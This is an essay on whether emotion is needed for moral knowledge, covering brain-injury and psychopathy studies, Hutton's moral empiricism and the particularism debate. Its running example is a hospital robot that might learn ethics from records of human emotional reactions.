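People use the hippocampus to picture scenes in their minds as well as to remember. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave Koenigs's scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage on both sides and to 11 healthy men. The patients approved of 33.8% of the harms in the difficult personal dilemmas, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men, and had higher skin conductance. People with too little feeling seem willing to sacrifice one person to save others, while those with too much refuse.

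However, the patients showed raised arousal in every kind of scenario, including one about whether to harvest ten bushels of turnips or twenty, so their arousal is not evidence of a special horror of killing. The patients said they had gone by gut feeling and mostly had not pictured the scenes, whereas the healthy men described vivid images and had worked out policies, such as sacrificing somebody only if he was already fatally wounded. McCormick and colleagues conclude that an aversion to harm took over because the patients could not visualise what would happen to the people they failed to save, which would mean that the patients' feelings responded to only part of the situation.

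Healthy people's answers also vary a good deal between studies. Koenigs's patients approved of 70.5% of the difficult sacrifices, not much more than the 65.0% approved by McCormick's healthy men. Only comparisons within a study are very informative, and those depend on groups of five or six patients.

Amitai Shenhav and Greene had people assess dilemmas by how upsetting each option was, how much good it would do, or how acceptable it was overall. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, report that the ventromedial region was most active for the overall judgement. Activity in the amygdala, which is involved in responding to threats and to other people's distress, was associated with fewer utilitarian answers, while ventromedial activity was associated with more. Shenhav and Greene concluded that the ventromedial region combines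 different kinds of value into a single summary.

Hu and Jiang object that this account doesn't fit the patients. If the region only combined signals, damaging it should let the aversion from the amygdala act unopposed, and the patients would refuse to sacrifice anybody. They propose that the region helps produce the aversion by checking an option against a principle such as "do not kill innocent people", and then adjusts the feeling to the circumstances. If that is correct, a person's horror at pushing the man already depends on a moral principle, and a machine that learned from records of her horror would learn the principle second-hand.

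Their account would also explain why these patients reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than healthy people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that a simple lack of emotion would predict the reverse. Hu and Jiang think the patients feel insulted but cannot overcome that feeling by considering the money. Koenigs and colleagues think such patients feel less for others but have trouble controlling their own frustration. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* treats the question as open, and adds that some of what the region contributes to moral judgement may not involve emotion.

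### Damasio's somatic markers

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio, one of Koenigs's co-authors, had already proposed a theory of what these patients lack. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis*, people learn to associate kinds of situation with the bodily states that accompanied earlier outcomes. Suppose a nurse once embarrassed a patient by discussing his results too loudly, and felt her stomach lurch when she saw his face. When she is about to do something similar, her ventromedial cortex reinstates that bodily state, or the brain simulates it without involving the body. The signal marks the option as bad, perhaps before she is aware of any reason, and she lowers her voice. Someone with ventromedial damage may know that patients dislike being overheard, but does not get this warning.

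The main evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw from four decks. Two pay well but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay less but make money overall. Damasio's group reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it, and learned to avoid it. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks.

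Critics have found other explanations for these results. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely in 2004 and found that the players generally knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well, so they may not have needed an unconscious hint. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah changed the order of the cards to remove this difficulty, patients with ventromedial damage played normally. Signals from the body are also probably not essential, because people with a disease that prevents most of these responses can still do well at the game.

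Moretto's results are what Damasio's hypothesis predicts, but the sweating might be a by-product of an evaluation that the brain would have made anyway. A weaker version of the hypothesis, that people choose partly by anticipating how bad an outcome would feel, survives most of the criticisms. But that version gives less reason to think that skin or pulse readings contain moral information that the person couldn't have reported.

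### Injury in childhood and injury in adulthood

Koenigs's patients had decades of ordinary emotional life before their injuries. Perhaps they could reject abandoning a baby without feeling much because they had learned long ago, partly through feeling, that it is wrong. To find out whether people need emotion to *acquire* moral knowledge, as well as to use it, researchers have to study people who lost normal emotional responses early in life.

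Phineas Gage, the best-known case of adult injury, was a 25-year-old railway foreman when an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of his brain in 1848. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013) report in *The neurobiology of moral sense* that he recovered physically but became insolent and profane, and showed little regard for other people. The change may have been less permanent than the usual story suggests, since Gage later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile. Marazziti and colleagues take his case to show that behaving morally requires more than knowing the rules. Koenigs's patients likewise had much more trouble with social emotions in daily life than with most of the test.

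The pattern seems to differ when the injury comes early. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable, middle-class homes with parents who had evidently tried to teach them how to behave, yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike typical patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, concentrating on avoiding punishment.

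In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues tested this more directly by giving simple moral scenarios to people with ventromedial damage from either childhood or adulthood. The childhood group was more likely than comparison participants to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody for their own benefit. The adult group rejected such acts, as healthy people do. The researchers concluded that the region is critical for developing a morality that goes beyond self-interest.

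This is the best evidence that feeling matters to learning right from wrong, but it comes from very few people. A child with a brain injury may also have trouble keeping friends or paying attention at school, and she may learn less about other people from the friendships she does have. Early damage could therefore disrupt her moral education in several ways besides dulling her emotions.

### What psychopathy shows

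Psychopathy, a pattern of personality that combines callousness, shallow emotion and lack of guilt with impulsive and antisocial behaviour, offers another way to study people with little emotional concern for others. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe weaker responses to signs of distress in the ventromedial and neighbouring regions of psychopathic prisoners, and a similar pattern involving the amygdala in young people with psychopathic traits. The psychologist James Blair traces the condition mainly to the amygdala, which people need in order to learn what to associate with reward and punishment. A child who hits her brother and sees him cry normally finds his crying unpleasant, and comes to find the idea of hitting him unpleasant too. If his distress doesn't bother her, she won't learn this from his crying.

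Blair used the distinction between moral and conventional rules to test what psychopathic people know. Young children already understand that hitting someone is wrong even if the teacher allows it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because the teacher forbids it. Similarly, a hospital could make midnight visits acceptable by changing its visiting hours, but most people would think it wrong to announce a stranger's diagnosis whatever the hospital's policy.

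In 1995 Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders in secure hospitals with ten other offenders. The psychopathic group largely failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, and mentioned the welfare of victims less often. Philosophers have often cited this result as evidence that people without normal feelings cannot fully understand morality. Unexpectedly, though, the psychopathic offenders treated conventional rules as if they were moral, saying that breaches of etiquette would be wrong even if the authorities permitted them. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed because they hoped to be released.

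Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to rule out this sort of strategy in 2012. They tested 109 prisoners with a forced choice, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything equally. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners separated moral from conventional wrongs. Some components of psychopathy did, and so did intelligence. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

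A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People higher in psychopathy gave somewhat more abnormal moral judgements, but the correlations were small, between about .1 and .2. We would expect much stronger correlations if callous people could not tell right from wrong. Most of them seem to know the answers but probably lack a reason to care. A defender of emotion's role in moral knowledge could reply that few psychopathic people feel nothing at all, and that they may have learned their answers from people with normal emotions. Both points are fair, but if the second is right, people can learn many correct moral judgements without sharing the feelings behind them.

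### Who would push the man?

Much of the evidence about psychopathy and brain damage comes from questionnaires that ask whether people approve of a sacrifice. The results are easy to misread because people can give the same answer for different reasons. A committed utilitarian would push the man because she cares equally about all six people, while someone else might push him because the idea of killing a stranger doesn't trouble him very much.

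Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, asked 1,339 people about the switch and the footbridge. Those who would push the man reported less *empathic concern* than those who would not (*d* = 0.51, a medium-sized difference). Empathic concern means warmth and compassion towards people in distress. Those who would push were no worse at taking other people's perspectives, and they rated ordinary wrongs, such as parking in a space for disabled people, much as the others did. A similar difference in empathic concern appeared among 896 people who read different dilemmas.

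Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, studied 331 people and found the same tendency in those who have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. Lower empathic concern accounted for it. But they also review evidence that some people reach the utilitarian answer by reasoning. For example, people with better working memory are more likely to approve of the sacrifice, and people are less likely to approve under time pressure.

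Both explanations may be true of different people. In *Cold or calculating*, Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013) studied 16 healthy adults and found that approval of sacrifices rose with a trait associated with low empathy and antisocial tendencies (*r* = .58) and also with enjoyment of effortful thinking (*r* = .51). The two traits were almost unrelated. Sixteen people is a very small sample for such correlations, but Guy Kahane and other colleagues followed up with larger studies in 2015. They found that people who approved of the sacrifices gave less money to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole, and were no more inclined than others to think we should make sacrifices for distant people in need.

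Ventromedial damage therefore does not seem to free people from emotion or make them impartial. The patients have lost much of their concern for the man on the bridge, but there is no sign that they have gained any for the five on the track. Answers to these dilemmas also may not predict conduct. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues gave people what appeared to be a real choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and diverting it to one. (No mouse received a shock.) People's answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

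### What people can judge without feeling

An adult who has learned right from wrong can apparently make most moral judgements with very little emotional response. The clear exceptions are cases in which two considerations she accepts conflict, and cases that depend on what somebody intended are probably exceptions too. The studies show that judgements in these cases depend on the ventromedial region, but not that they depend on feeling. The argument that emotion is necessary is stronger in principle for children, because it would explain why early injuries harm moral judgement so much more than later ones, but it remains tentative because so few people have had early injuries of this kind.

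Someone who suffered ventromedial damage as an adult would therefore probably know that the robot shouldn't read out a diagnosis on a crowded ward, because the confidentiality rule is familiar and nothing conflicts with it. She would find it harder to judge what the robot should do if the patient was nearly deaf, too ill to move and needed to hear about a dangerous drug reaction immediately.

Like the usual tests of language models, the dilemmas also came with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Feeling may be especially useful before that, when a person still has to notice those facts. It may, for example, draw a visitor's attention to the man in the next bed who has stopped reading his newspaper and is listening. The dilemma studies did not test whether feeling has this effect.

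## Can an emotion give a person moral knowledge?

The visitor on the ward is angry with the robot, and she is right that it has done something wrong. But someone who got angry at everything robots did would also have been right, and we wouldn't say that she *knew* the robot had done something wrong. If the visitor's anger is no more reliable than that person's, a machine can learn from a record of it only how she is likely to react next time. The studies of brain injuries examine what causes moral judgements, which doesn't settle whether emotions are reliable, because an unreliable emotion can also cause a judgement.

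*Moral empiricism* is the view that people can acquire ethical knowledge through emotional experiences. The philosopher James Hutton is one of its main recent defenders. In *Moral Experience* (2022), he used the term more broadly to include *perceptual intuitionism*, the theory that people can perceive wrongness much as they perceive shapes. He prefers the emotion-based theory, but in *Emotion-enriched moral perception* (2024) he also takes seriously a mixture of the two, in which an emotion alters what a person perceives. On that theory, the visitor's anger would make her hear the announcement itself as wrong.

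The view is attractive because it might end a regress. Suppose somebody asks the visitor why the robot shouldn't have done it, and she mentions confidentiality. If he asks why confidentiality matters, she can say something about dignity, and he can ask about that. Unless she is entitled to hold some moral belief without deriving it from another, the questions never end. Philosophers have often stopped them by appealing to a special faculty of moral insight, which is hard to reconcile with what we know about the mind. Moral empiricists need only emotions such as guilt, indignation and gratitude, which everybody agrees people have.

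### Is an emotion like a perception?

Many moral empiricists think that it can. Like a perception, an emotion can arise involuntarily and persist whatever the person believes. A stick half under water looks bent to somebody who knows it is straight, and a passenger can be afraid of flying while believing that the plane is safe. Christine Tappolet argues that being afraid of a dog gives you at least some justification for believing that it is dangerous, though other evidence may override it. Sabine Roeser holds that a moral emotion is both a feeling and a judgement of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories that treat emotions as judgements have trouble with the nervous passenger, who would have to judge both that the flight is dangerous and that it isn't.

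Michael Brady thinks emotions don't justify beliefs in the way perceptions do. If someone asks how you know there is a dog outside, "I can see it" is a good answer. If they ask how you know the dog is dangerous, "I'm afraid of it" is a poor one. Seeing something normally removes the need for further reasons, whereas feeling an emotion leads us to look for them. On this view, the visitor's anger prompts her to find out what was wrong with the announcement. When she notices that the whole ward was listening, that fact is her evidence, and her anger adds nothing to it.

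Robert Cowan and others reply that the facts don't provide all the justification. The visitor may know that the ward was listening, but she still has to conclude from this that the robot did wrong, and her anger may be what justifies that step. She mentions the listeners rather than her anger because, to an angry person, they are so obviously the problem. This is a good answer, but it is incomplete because emotions also depend on what people care about. Nobody is sad about a broken vase unless they wanted to keep it, and a prospector who takes a pebble for gold because he badly wants some has no reason to think he is rich. So a moral empiricist has to say which concerns are sound. If the empiricist relies on emotion to pick them out, her argument is circular, and if she relies on something else, emotion no longer ends the regress of justification. She could make the weaker claim that an emotion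 justifies a belief only when it also coheres with the person's other beliefs.

In a 1996 talk, the philosopher P. S. Greenspan took a position between Tappolet's and Brady's. She thought that a vague unease about a plan can be part of the evidence for a moral judgement, and sometimes contains more accurate information than a person's worked-out moral opinions. But she warned that people say "I feel that" to avoid giving reasons, and that it may take serious work to find out what a feeling is about.

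Rationalists deny that emotions are evidence. Frances Kamm builds moral theory on her responses to particular cases, but she insists that these are judgements, not emotional responses. She thinks the correct ones are truths we can know without experience, as in mathematics. The Stoics had a more drastic objection. They thought that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, so a patient who weeps because her illness has come back is falsely judging the illness to be bad.

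Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, doubt that anybody can follow Kamm's policy, because much emotional processing is unconscious and people often can't tell whether it has influenced their judgments. They add that if moral intuition were like mathematical insight, an injury that spared mathematical reasoning should spare moral intuition too, but patients with ventromedial damage give unusual answers to the hardest dilemmas. Kamm could answer that this only shows how much emotion distorts everyone else's answers, and the brain data alone aren't enough to settle the disagreement.

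### The moralistic fallacy

Moral empiricists care whether an emotion is fitting, not whether it is morally acceptable to feel it. D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) coined the term *moralistic fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao (2023) cites two of their examples in *The good fit*. It may be wrong to laugh at a racist joke, but it doesn't follow that the joke isn't funny. A widower may owe it to his children not to give way to grief, but his wife's death is no less of a loss.

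Conversely, an unfitting emotion can be admirable. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023) describes a lorry driver who kills a young child through no fault of his own. His guilt is unfitting because he is not to blame, yet we admire him for feeling it. The book argues that guilt can also be fitting when the person did nothing wrong. Its example is Agamemnon, who in the Greek myth sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Even if he ought to have done so, his guilt may be fitting. Hutton is stricter and counts guilt as fitting only when the person is to blame for a wrong. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right about Agamemnon, a person could feel fitting guilt, infer that she had done wrong, and be mistaken.

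Yao thinks that philosophers have taken the warning too far. In the cases of the joke and the widower's grief, a duty or the effects on other people count against having an accurate emotion. But we also criticise people morally for what they fail to recognise. If a consultant feels contempt for a hospital cleaner, his fault is that he doesn't recognise her worth, which makes his contempt inaccurate as well as objectionable. D'Arms and Jacobson's counterexample is a brave warrior who feels no fear before a battle he must win, although the danger is real. Virtue seems to require him to lack a fitting emotion. Even so, Yao seems right about contempt. If we morally criticise an emotion because the person has misjudged something, we may infer that the emotion is unfitting, but not if we criticise it because it will do harm.

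### The unreliability problem

*Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* (Hutton, 2025) begins with an imaginary person whose emotions are never wrong. She is the sage of Confucian ethics, whose heart has come to agree completely with what is proper. She feels indignant only when somebody has done wrong, so if she believes what her emotions suggest, those beliefs will all be true.

The rest of us fall short of this for two reasons. One is that our upbringing has distorted what we are sensitive to. Someone who grows up in a homophobic society will probably feel indignant when a gay couple kiss in public, though the couple are doing nothing wrong. Every society has moral flaws, so everyone's sensitivities are probably distorted in some way. The other reason is that irrelevant conditions add noise to our emotional responses. A person with a hangover, or with a neighbour's lawnmower running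 outside, is more likely to take offence at an innocent remark. Hutton tentatively adds foul smells as another example, though the disgust experiments give it little support.

These failings cause trouble for moral empiricism because of a common assumption that a habit of forming beliefs can produce knowledge only if it is *reliable*, meaning that a high enough proportion of the beliefs are true. Our ethical emotions are often unfitting, so anyone who always trusted them would form many false beliefs. The habit would therefore be unreliable, and even the true beliefs it produced would not be knowledge. Hutton calls this the *unreliability problem*.

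Earlier moral empiricists had answers to the objection that emotions are unreliable. Roeser denied that they are unreliable enough to matter, Tappolet denied that knowledge requires a reliable process, and others claimed such knowledge only for people with exceptionally good emotions. Hutton finds none of these answers satisfying. He accepts that most people's emotions are unreliable, but argues that their beliefs can still be reliable.

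### Amina's thousand emotions

He explains how with an example about eyesight. Amina and Saira both see well by day, when 99% of their visual experiences are accurate, and badly at night, when only half are. Amina believes everything she sees. In 1,000 experiences, split evenly between day and night, she forms 745 true beliefs and 255 false ones. Saira withholds judgement after dark, so she forms only 500 beliefs, of which 495 are true. Her beliefs are 99% reliable and Amina's are 74.5% reliable, even though their eyesight is equally good.

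Saira treats darkness as a *defeater*, a sign that leads her not to form a belief she would otherwise have formed. Emotions may come with similar signs, such as *metaemotions*, which are emotions about other emotions. For example, the visitor is embarrassed to find herself so angry. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 ethical emotions Amina has are fitting, and she feels uneasy about 160 of the 200 unfitting emotions and 40 of the 800 fitting ones. If she withholds belief whenever she feels uneasy, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones.

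She may also feel doubt about whether anyone has really done wrong. Like unease, doubt accompanies 160 unfitting emotions and 40 fitting ones. The two mostly occur together, but one doubt in five accompanies an emotion that caused her no unease. One or both accompany 192 of the 200 unfitting emotions and 48 of the 800 fitting ones.

| When Amina believes what her emotion suggests | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share true |
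|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Unless she feels uneasy about the emotion | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Unless she feels uneasy or doubtful | 752 | 8 | 98.9% |

A gardener who misidentifies one or two flowers in a hundred can still know that the one in front of her is a fuchsia. Hutton thinks we should say the same of Amina, whose way of forming beliefs is now reliable. He favours *virtue reliabilism* here, the theory that a person knows something when she reaches the truth because of such reliability.

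Amina can also look for other signs that an emotion is unfitting, such as an irritable mood that nothing in her situation justifies. A backpacker who feels wary after several strangers have cheated him may have good reason for his mood, but someone who is on edge because of a lawnmower does not. Amina can also check an emotion against her other beliefs or other people's reactions. If she and a friend each have an independent 95% chance of noticing when an emotion is unfitting, the chance that at least one of them will notice is 99.75%.

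### When the warning signs are missing

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on figures that Hutton made up as an illustration. In his example, Amina's unease accompanies 80% of her unfitting emotions and only 5% of her fitting ones. It therefore detects unfitting emotions very well, although Hutton describes it as no more reliable than her emotions because each is right four times in five. If the unease instead accompanied 30% of the unfitting emotions and 15% of the fitting ones, it would still be twice as likely to occur with an unfitting emotion. But she would then form 680 true beliefs and 140 false ones, so only 83% of her beliefs would be true. A weak sign is enough to improve her beliefs, as Hutton says, but not to turn them into knowledge.

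The second filter also relies on the assumption that doubt catches the unfitting emotions that unease misses as often as it catches unfitting emotions in general. Unease misses 40 of them, and doubt then catches 32 of these, or 80%, which is its general rate. This is plausible when the mistakes come from a bad mood, but much less so when they come from a prejudice. If the same childhood shaped a person's indignation, her embarrassment and her doubts, they will tend to go wrong together. In the extreme case, doubt would catch only what unease had already caught, and she would stay at 95%.

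Unease can also be about the wrong thing. The visitor may be embarrassed by her anger because she was brought up not to make a fuss, which has no bearing on whether the robot did wrong. If she discards her anger for that reason, she commits something like the moralistic fallacy and loses knowledge she could have had, even though she forms no false belief.

The argument is weakest where a whole society shares a prejudice. Suppose that half of Amina's 200 unfitting emotions come from passing moods, which her two filters catch as before, and the other half come from a prejudice against gay people that nobody around her questions. She feels no unease or doubt about the emotions that come from the prejudice. She is left with 752 true beliefs and 104 false ones, so 88% are true. That average overstates her reliability about gay people, because 100 of the 104 false beliefs are about them. When she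 disapproves of a gay couple, she is nearly always wrong and never has any warning. Her friends won't help if they grew up with the same prejudice, since their chances of noticing a mistake are not independent of hers.

The signs can even mislead. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty about it, because everyone he knows regards it as theft. His sympathy for Jim is fitting, but his guilt looks like a warning against it, so if he had followed Amina's policy, he would have distrusted his best moral response.

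Hutton accepts a good deal of this. He says that someone raised with a pervasively defective moral ideology is an obvious exception to his claims about checking emotions against beliefs. In less extreme cases, he thinks a person with some sound moral beliefs can gradually improve. She uses those beliefs to reject some of her unfitting emotions, which leads her to form better beliefs that she can use to reject more. For example, she may notice that she doesn't object when a man and a woman kiss in public, and find no relevant difference between that kiss and one that does bother her. This works as long as her beliefs clash with unfitting emotions more often than with fitting ones, a condition that Huck's beliefs about slavery don't meet.

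Hutton also thinks that people may have to seek this kind of knowledge together. He cites the feminist consciousness-raising groups of the 1960s, in which women pooled their feelings to learn from them. Such groups may be the best way to counter shared prejudice, because a woman who has privately dismissed her resentment as unreasonable may reconsider when she finds that others feel it too. But it matters who is in the group, since the women's husbands, meeting on their own, might have confirmed a different set of feelings.

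He sets three limits on his conclusion. It applies only to people who have learned to notice the warning signs and to withhold belief when they occur. It does not cover people whose unfitting emotions come with too few signs, however attentive they are. The emotions must also be fairly reliable to begin with, so people whose feelings are severely out of line with the moral truth cannot get moral knowledge from them. He accepts this last implication, though it is unwelcome. He also grants that if a theory like act-utilitarianism, on which the right act is always the one with the best consequences, were true, everybody's emotions would probably be too misleading for any filtering to fix.

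What Hutton has established is that unreliable emotions do not rule out moral knowledge. Whether many people actually have it depends on how often their unease and doubt accompany unfitting emotions, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this without already knowing which emotions are unfitting. Saira can go back in the morning and check what she saw. Francis Hutcheson raised the same difficulty in 1728, when he asked how we could tell whether our moral sense was healthy, given that a sick person's palate dislikes good food. He answered that we don't correct our sense of colour by reasoning, either. We find out which conditions are good for seeing and look again. That is sensible advice, but people agree about what counts as good light much more than they agree about what counts as a good moral upbringing. (The filter is also a problem for anyone who collects emotional responses,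 since a record of the visitor's anger may omit her embarrassment about it.)

### Learning from experience

Allman and Woodward, like Railton, think that feelings can learn from experience, and they ask which experiences would make them trustworthy. They describe two nurses caring for a premature baby. The novice noticed that the baby was a little lethargic and that her temperature had dropped but was still normal, and thought she was stable. The experienced nurse thought that the baby "just looked funny". The baby's skin was mottled and her belly was slightly rounded, and she turned out to have an early infection that would probably have killed her. Over the years, later tests had shown the experienced nurse whether her judgements were right, and she had learned to combine the signs without being able to state a rule for doing so.

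Allman and Woodward think that people can train their moral intuitions in a similar way. Real moral choices often depend on what others intend, how they will react and whether they will feel insulted, and people can learn much of this by simulating others' feelings in themselves. Their example is American interrogators in Iraq, who used sexual humiliation and religious insults on prisoners. The officials who authorised these methods seem to have weighed the value of the information against a few obvious drawbacks. They underestimated the humiliation and failed to foresee that guards would use the methods far more widely than the rules allowed. Somebody who felt revulsion at the plan would have been more likely to take both into account.

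They contrast this with the response of a woman who had suffered frontal brain damage early in life. She watched a film in which a concentration-camp survivor recalled how he and two other boys had promised to stick together. When one of the boys began to limp, soldiers shot him, and his friends were too frightened to protest. Asked what the survivor felt, most people include guilt or shame among the three strongest emotions, but she listed pain, anger and sadness. She rated his silence as mildly acceptable because protesting would have meant three deaths instead of one. She may have been right that he should have kept quiet, but she seems to have overlooked the promise and the friendship. She is only one patient, though her answers fit what Koenigs's patients said about the hardest dilemmas.

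Some of the other evidence is less reliable. Allman and Woodward cite an experiment in which shoppers were happier with complicated purchases if they had not deliberated about them, but a large replication in 2015 found no such advantage. It is still plausible that people who deliberate attend to a few considerations and neglect the rest.

Their theory also implies that many intuitions deserve no weight. They would trust John McCain's intuitions about torture, which he had suffered as a prisoner of war, over those of Dick Cheney, who had not. They are suspicious of intuitions about a terrorist who will reveal the location of a bomb if and only if someone tortures him, because nobody has learned from cases in which torture is certain to work and certain not to spread. The footbridge dilemma seems open to the same doubt. A critic of Roeser made the related point that an emotion about an abstract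 case can respond only to what the description includes. In her reply, *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser agreed that emotions are not equally reliable in concrete and abstract cases, and added that abstraction can leave people too far removed from events to understand how they affect those involved.

The main difficulty is whether people get feedback on their moral mistakes. If a nurse gives a baby the wrong treatment, the baby gets worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anything comparable follows a moral mistake. Railton suggests that empathy can provide this feedback, since it gives us an unpleasant sense of the harm we cause. But a doctor who sees a patient weep at bad news gets the same unpleasant feeling, although she has done nothing wrong. She can learn through empathy that her patients suffer or disapprove, but that is different from learning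 that their disapproval is justified.

Allman and Woodward compare an intuition to an alarm bell, which calls attention to a situation without proving that anything is wrong. They expect people to look for independent support afterwards, and they don't claim that feeling alone can give a person moral knowledge. Their view is close to Brady's. Someone might object that people should skip the alarm and examine the morally relevant features directly. Allman and Woodward reply that people who rely on deliberation or a tidy moral theory tend to leave out some aspects of a complex problem, and an intuition may be their only hint of what they have missed.

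## Why might particular situations call for feeling rather than rules?

The experienced nurse could tell that the baby was ill before she could explain how she knew, but a textbook can list signs of infection such as mottled skin and a slightly rounded belly. If somebody could write a similar list of everything that makes it right or wrong to read out test results, the hospital could program it into the robot and ignore how anyone feels. *Moral generalists* think that morality rests on principles, so they expect something like this list to exist, even if it is long. *Moral particularists* doubt that it does, and some think that nobody can see what matters in a situation without caring about what is at stake.

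### When the same fact counts the other way

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, starts from *holism about reasons*, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another, or make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark, but only if the audience will appreciate it, a condition Dancy calls an *enabler*. If the remark is also offensive, that may *defeat* the reason, so that the humour no longer counts in favour of making it at all. An overly sombre mood can *intensify* the reason, because people need cheering up.

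If somebody else on the ward can hear, that is normally a reason for the robot to keep quiet. But suppose the listener is the patient's daughter, and he has asked her to sit with him because he forgets what doctors tell him. Her being able to hear is then a reason for the robot to speak. If the only other person in the room is under anaesthetic, that person's presence hardly matters.

Holism is compatible with rules, however. The hospital could cover all these cases by telling the robot not to read out results when anyone the patient hasn't invited is awake and within earshot. Generalists point out that Kant seems to have accepted both holism and rules, holding that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents". But it is no accident that the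 daughter's presence counts differently from a stranger's, since the patient has chosen to tell her and not the stranger.

Some facts may also count the same way in every situation. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, always counts against an act. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weaker particularism that allows for this, since it claims only that some considerations vary. The weaker view is more plausible, and it is still a problem for the robot's designers if those considerations vary in too many ways to list.

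### Seeing what belongs together

John McDowell, whose work influenced Dancy, argued that however carefully someone wrote down rules for what virtue requires, a case would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. Graff (2024) gives the example of a healthcare robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. He refuses, and the robot has to decide whether to tell his family. The right choice depends on whether he is competent to decide for himself and whether his relatives are overbearing. A designer could write a rule about relatives who are "appropriately concerned", but would then need further rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show by their tone of voice, by how often they visit and in countless other ways.

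McDowell thought that good people know what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way rather than by applying universal principles. Generalists can also reply to this that a fluent speaker hears at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, even though grammar has rules. Similarly, the nurse could respond quickly and be unable to explain herself even if she is following a rule that she has learned without knowing it.

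A more radical claim is that the acts covered by a moral concept may have no pattern that someone without the concern behind it could see. Philosophers call this *shapelessness*. For example, a patient might be humiliated when a nurse says "good boy" to a retired judge for finishing his soup, when two doctors discuss a woman's weight across her bed as if she weren't there, or when the robot tells the ward that a man is incontinent. An outsider with a full physical description of these events, but no idea why people mind about their dignity, would have no reason to group them together. He might also wrongly include an old friend who says "good boy" to the judge as a joke. McDowell thought an outsider may have to enter into the concern, at least in imagination, before he can apply the concept to new cases.

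In *Seeing and Caring* (1995), the philosopher Margaret Little gave emotion two roles in moral knowledge. First, people who care about others are more likely to notice morally important details, as a visitor who is fond of the judge might notice him put down his spoon. Little thought this role important but contingent. A nosy visitor might notice the spoon too. Second, she held that a person must have certain emotions and motives to understand moral concepts *autonomously*. Somebody who had never cared about humiliation might learn which acts other people call humiliating, but he would be relying on their understanding.

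The second claim is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence from psychopathy, since callous people mostly give the usual answers about right and wrong. In reply, Little could say that they took these answers from other people, or that most of them feel something. But if taking answers from others works this well, a machine may be able to do it too.

### If people can learn it, there is a pattern

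Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with an example of how facts guide moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she did wrong. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide she was right. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement. We made each judgement in response to a description of what happened.

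Their argument against particularism starts from how we learned to use moral words. Each of us heard people use words like "wrong" for a limited number of acts, and we can now apply those words to acts we have never come across. If the wrong acts had nothing in common that could be described without moral words, the acts we heard about would not help us judge new ones. So there must be a pattern, and competent speakers must have learned it, even if they can't say what it is. This might encourage the robot's designers, because a machine without feelings could perhaps learn the same pattern.

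Jackson, Pettit and Smith also rely on the principle that a word applies to something because of what the thing is like. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, concludes that this principle does not refute shapelessness, which he considers tenable. A particularist can agree that each humiliating act is humiliating because of its natural features but deny that the same features recur each time. The reply is fair, but it does not explain how a child who has seen ten humiliating acts recognises the eleventh.

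The particularist's best explanation is that children already laugh, flinch and take offence in much the same way as the adults who teach them, so they tend to extend the adults' examples in the same direction. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this, because human reactions are part of the natural world and a pattern that depends on them is still a pattern. Its description would just be much longer and include a good deal about people. A machine might then fail to find the pattern in the acts alone but succeed if it also had information about how people react to them. This is probably the best philosophical argument for training machines on records of people's emotional reactions.

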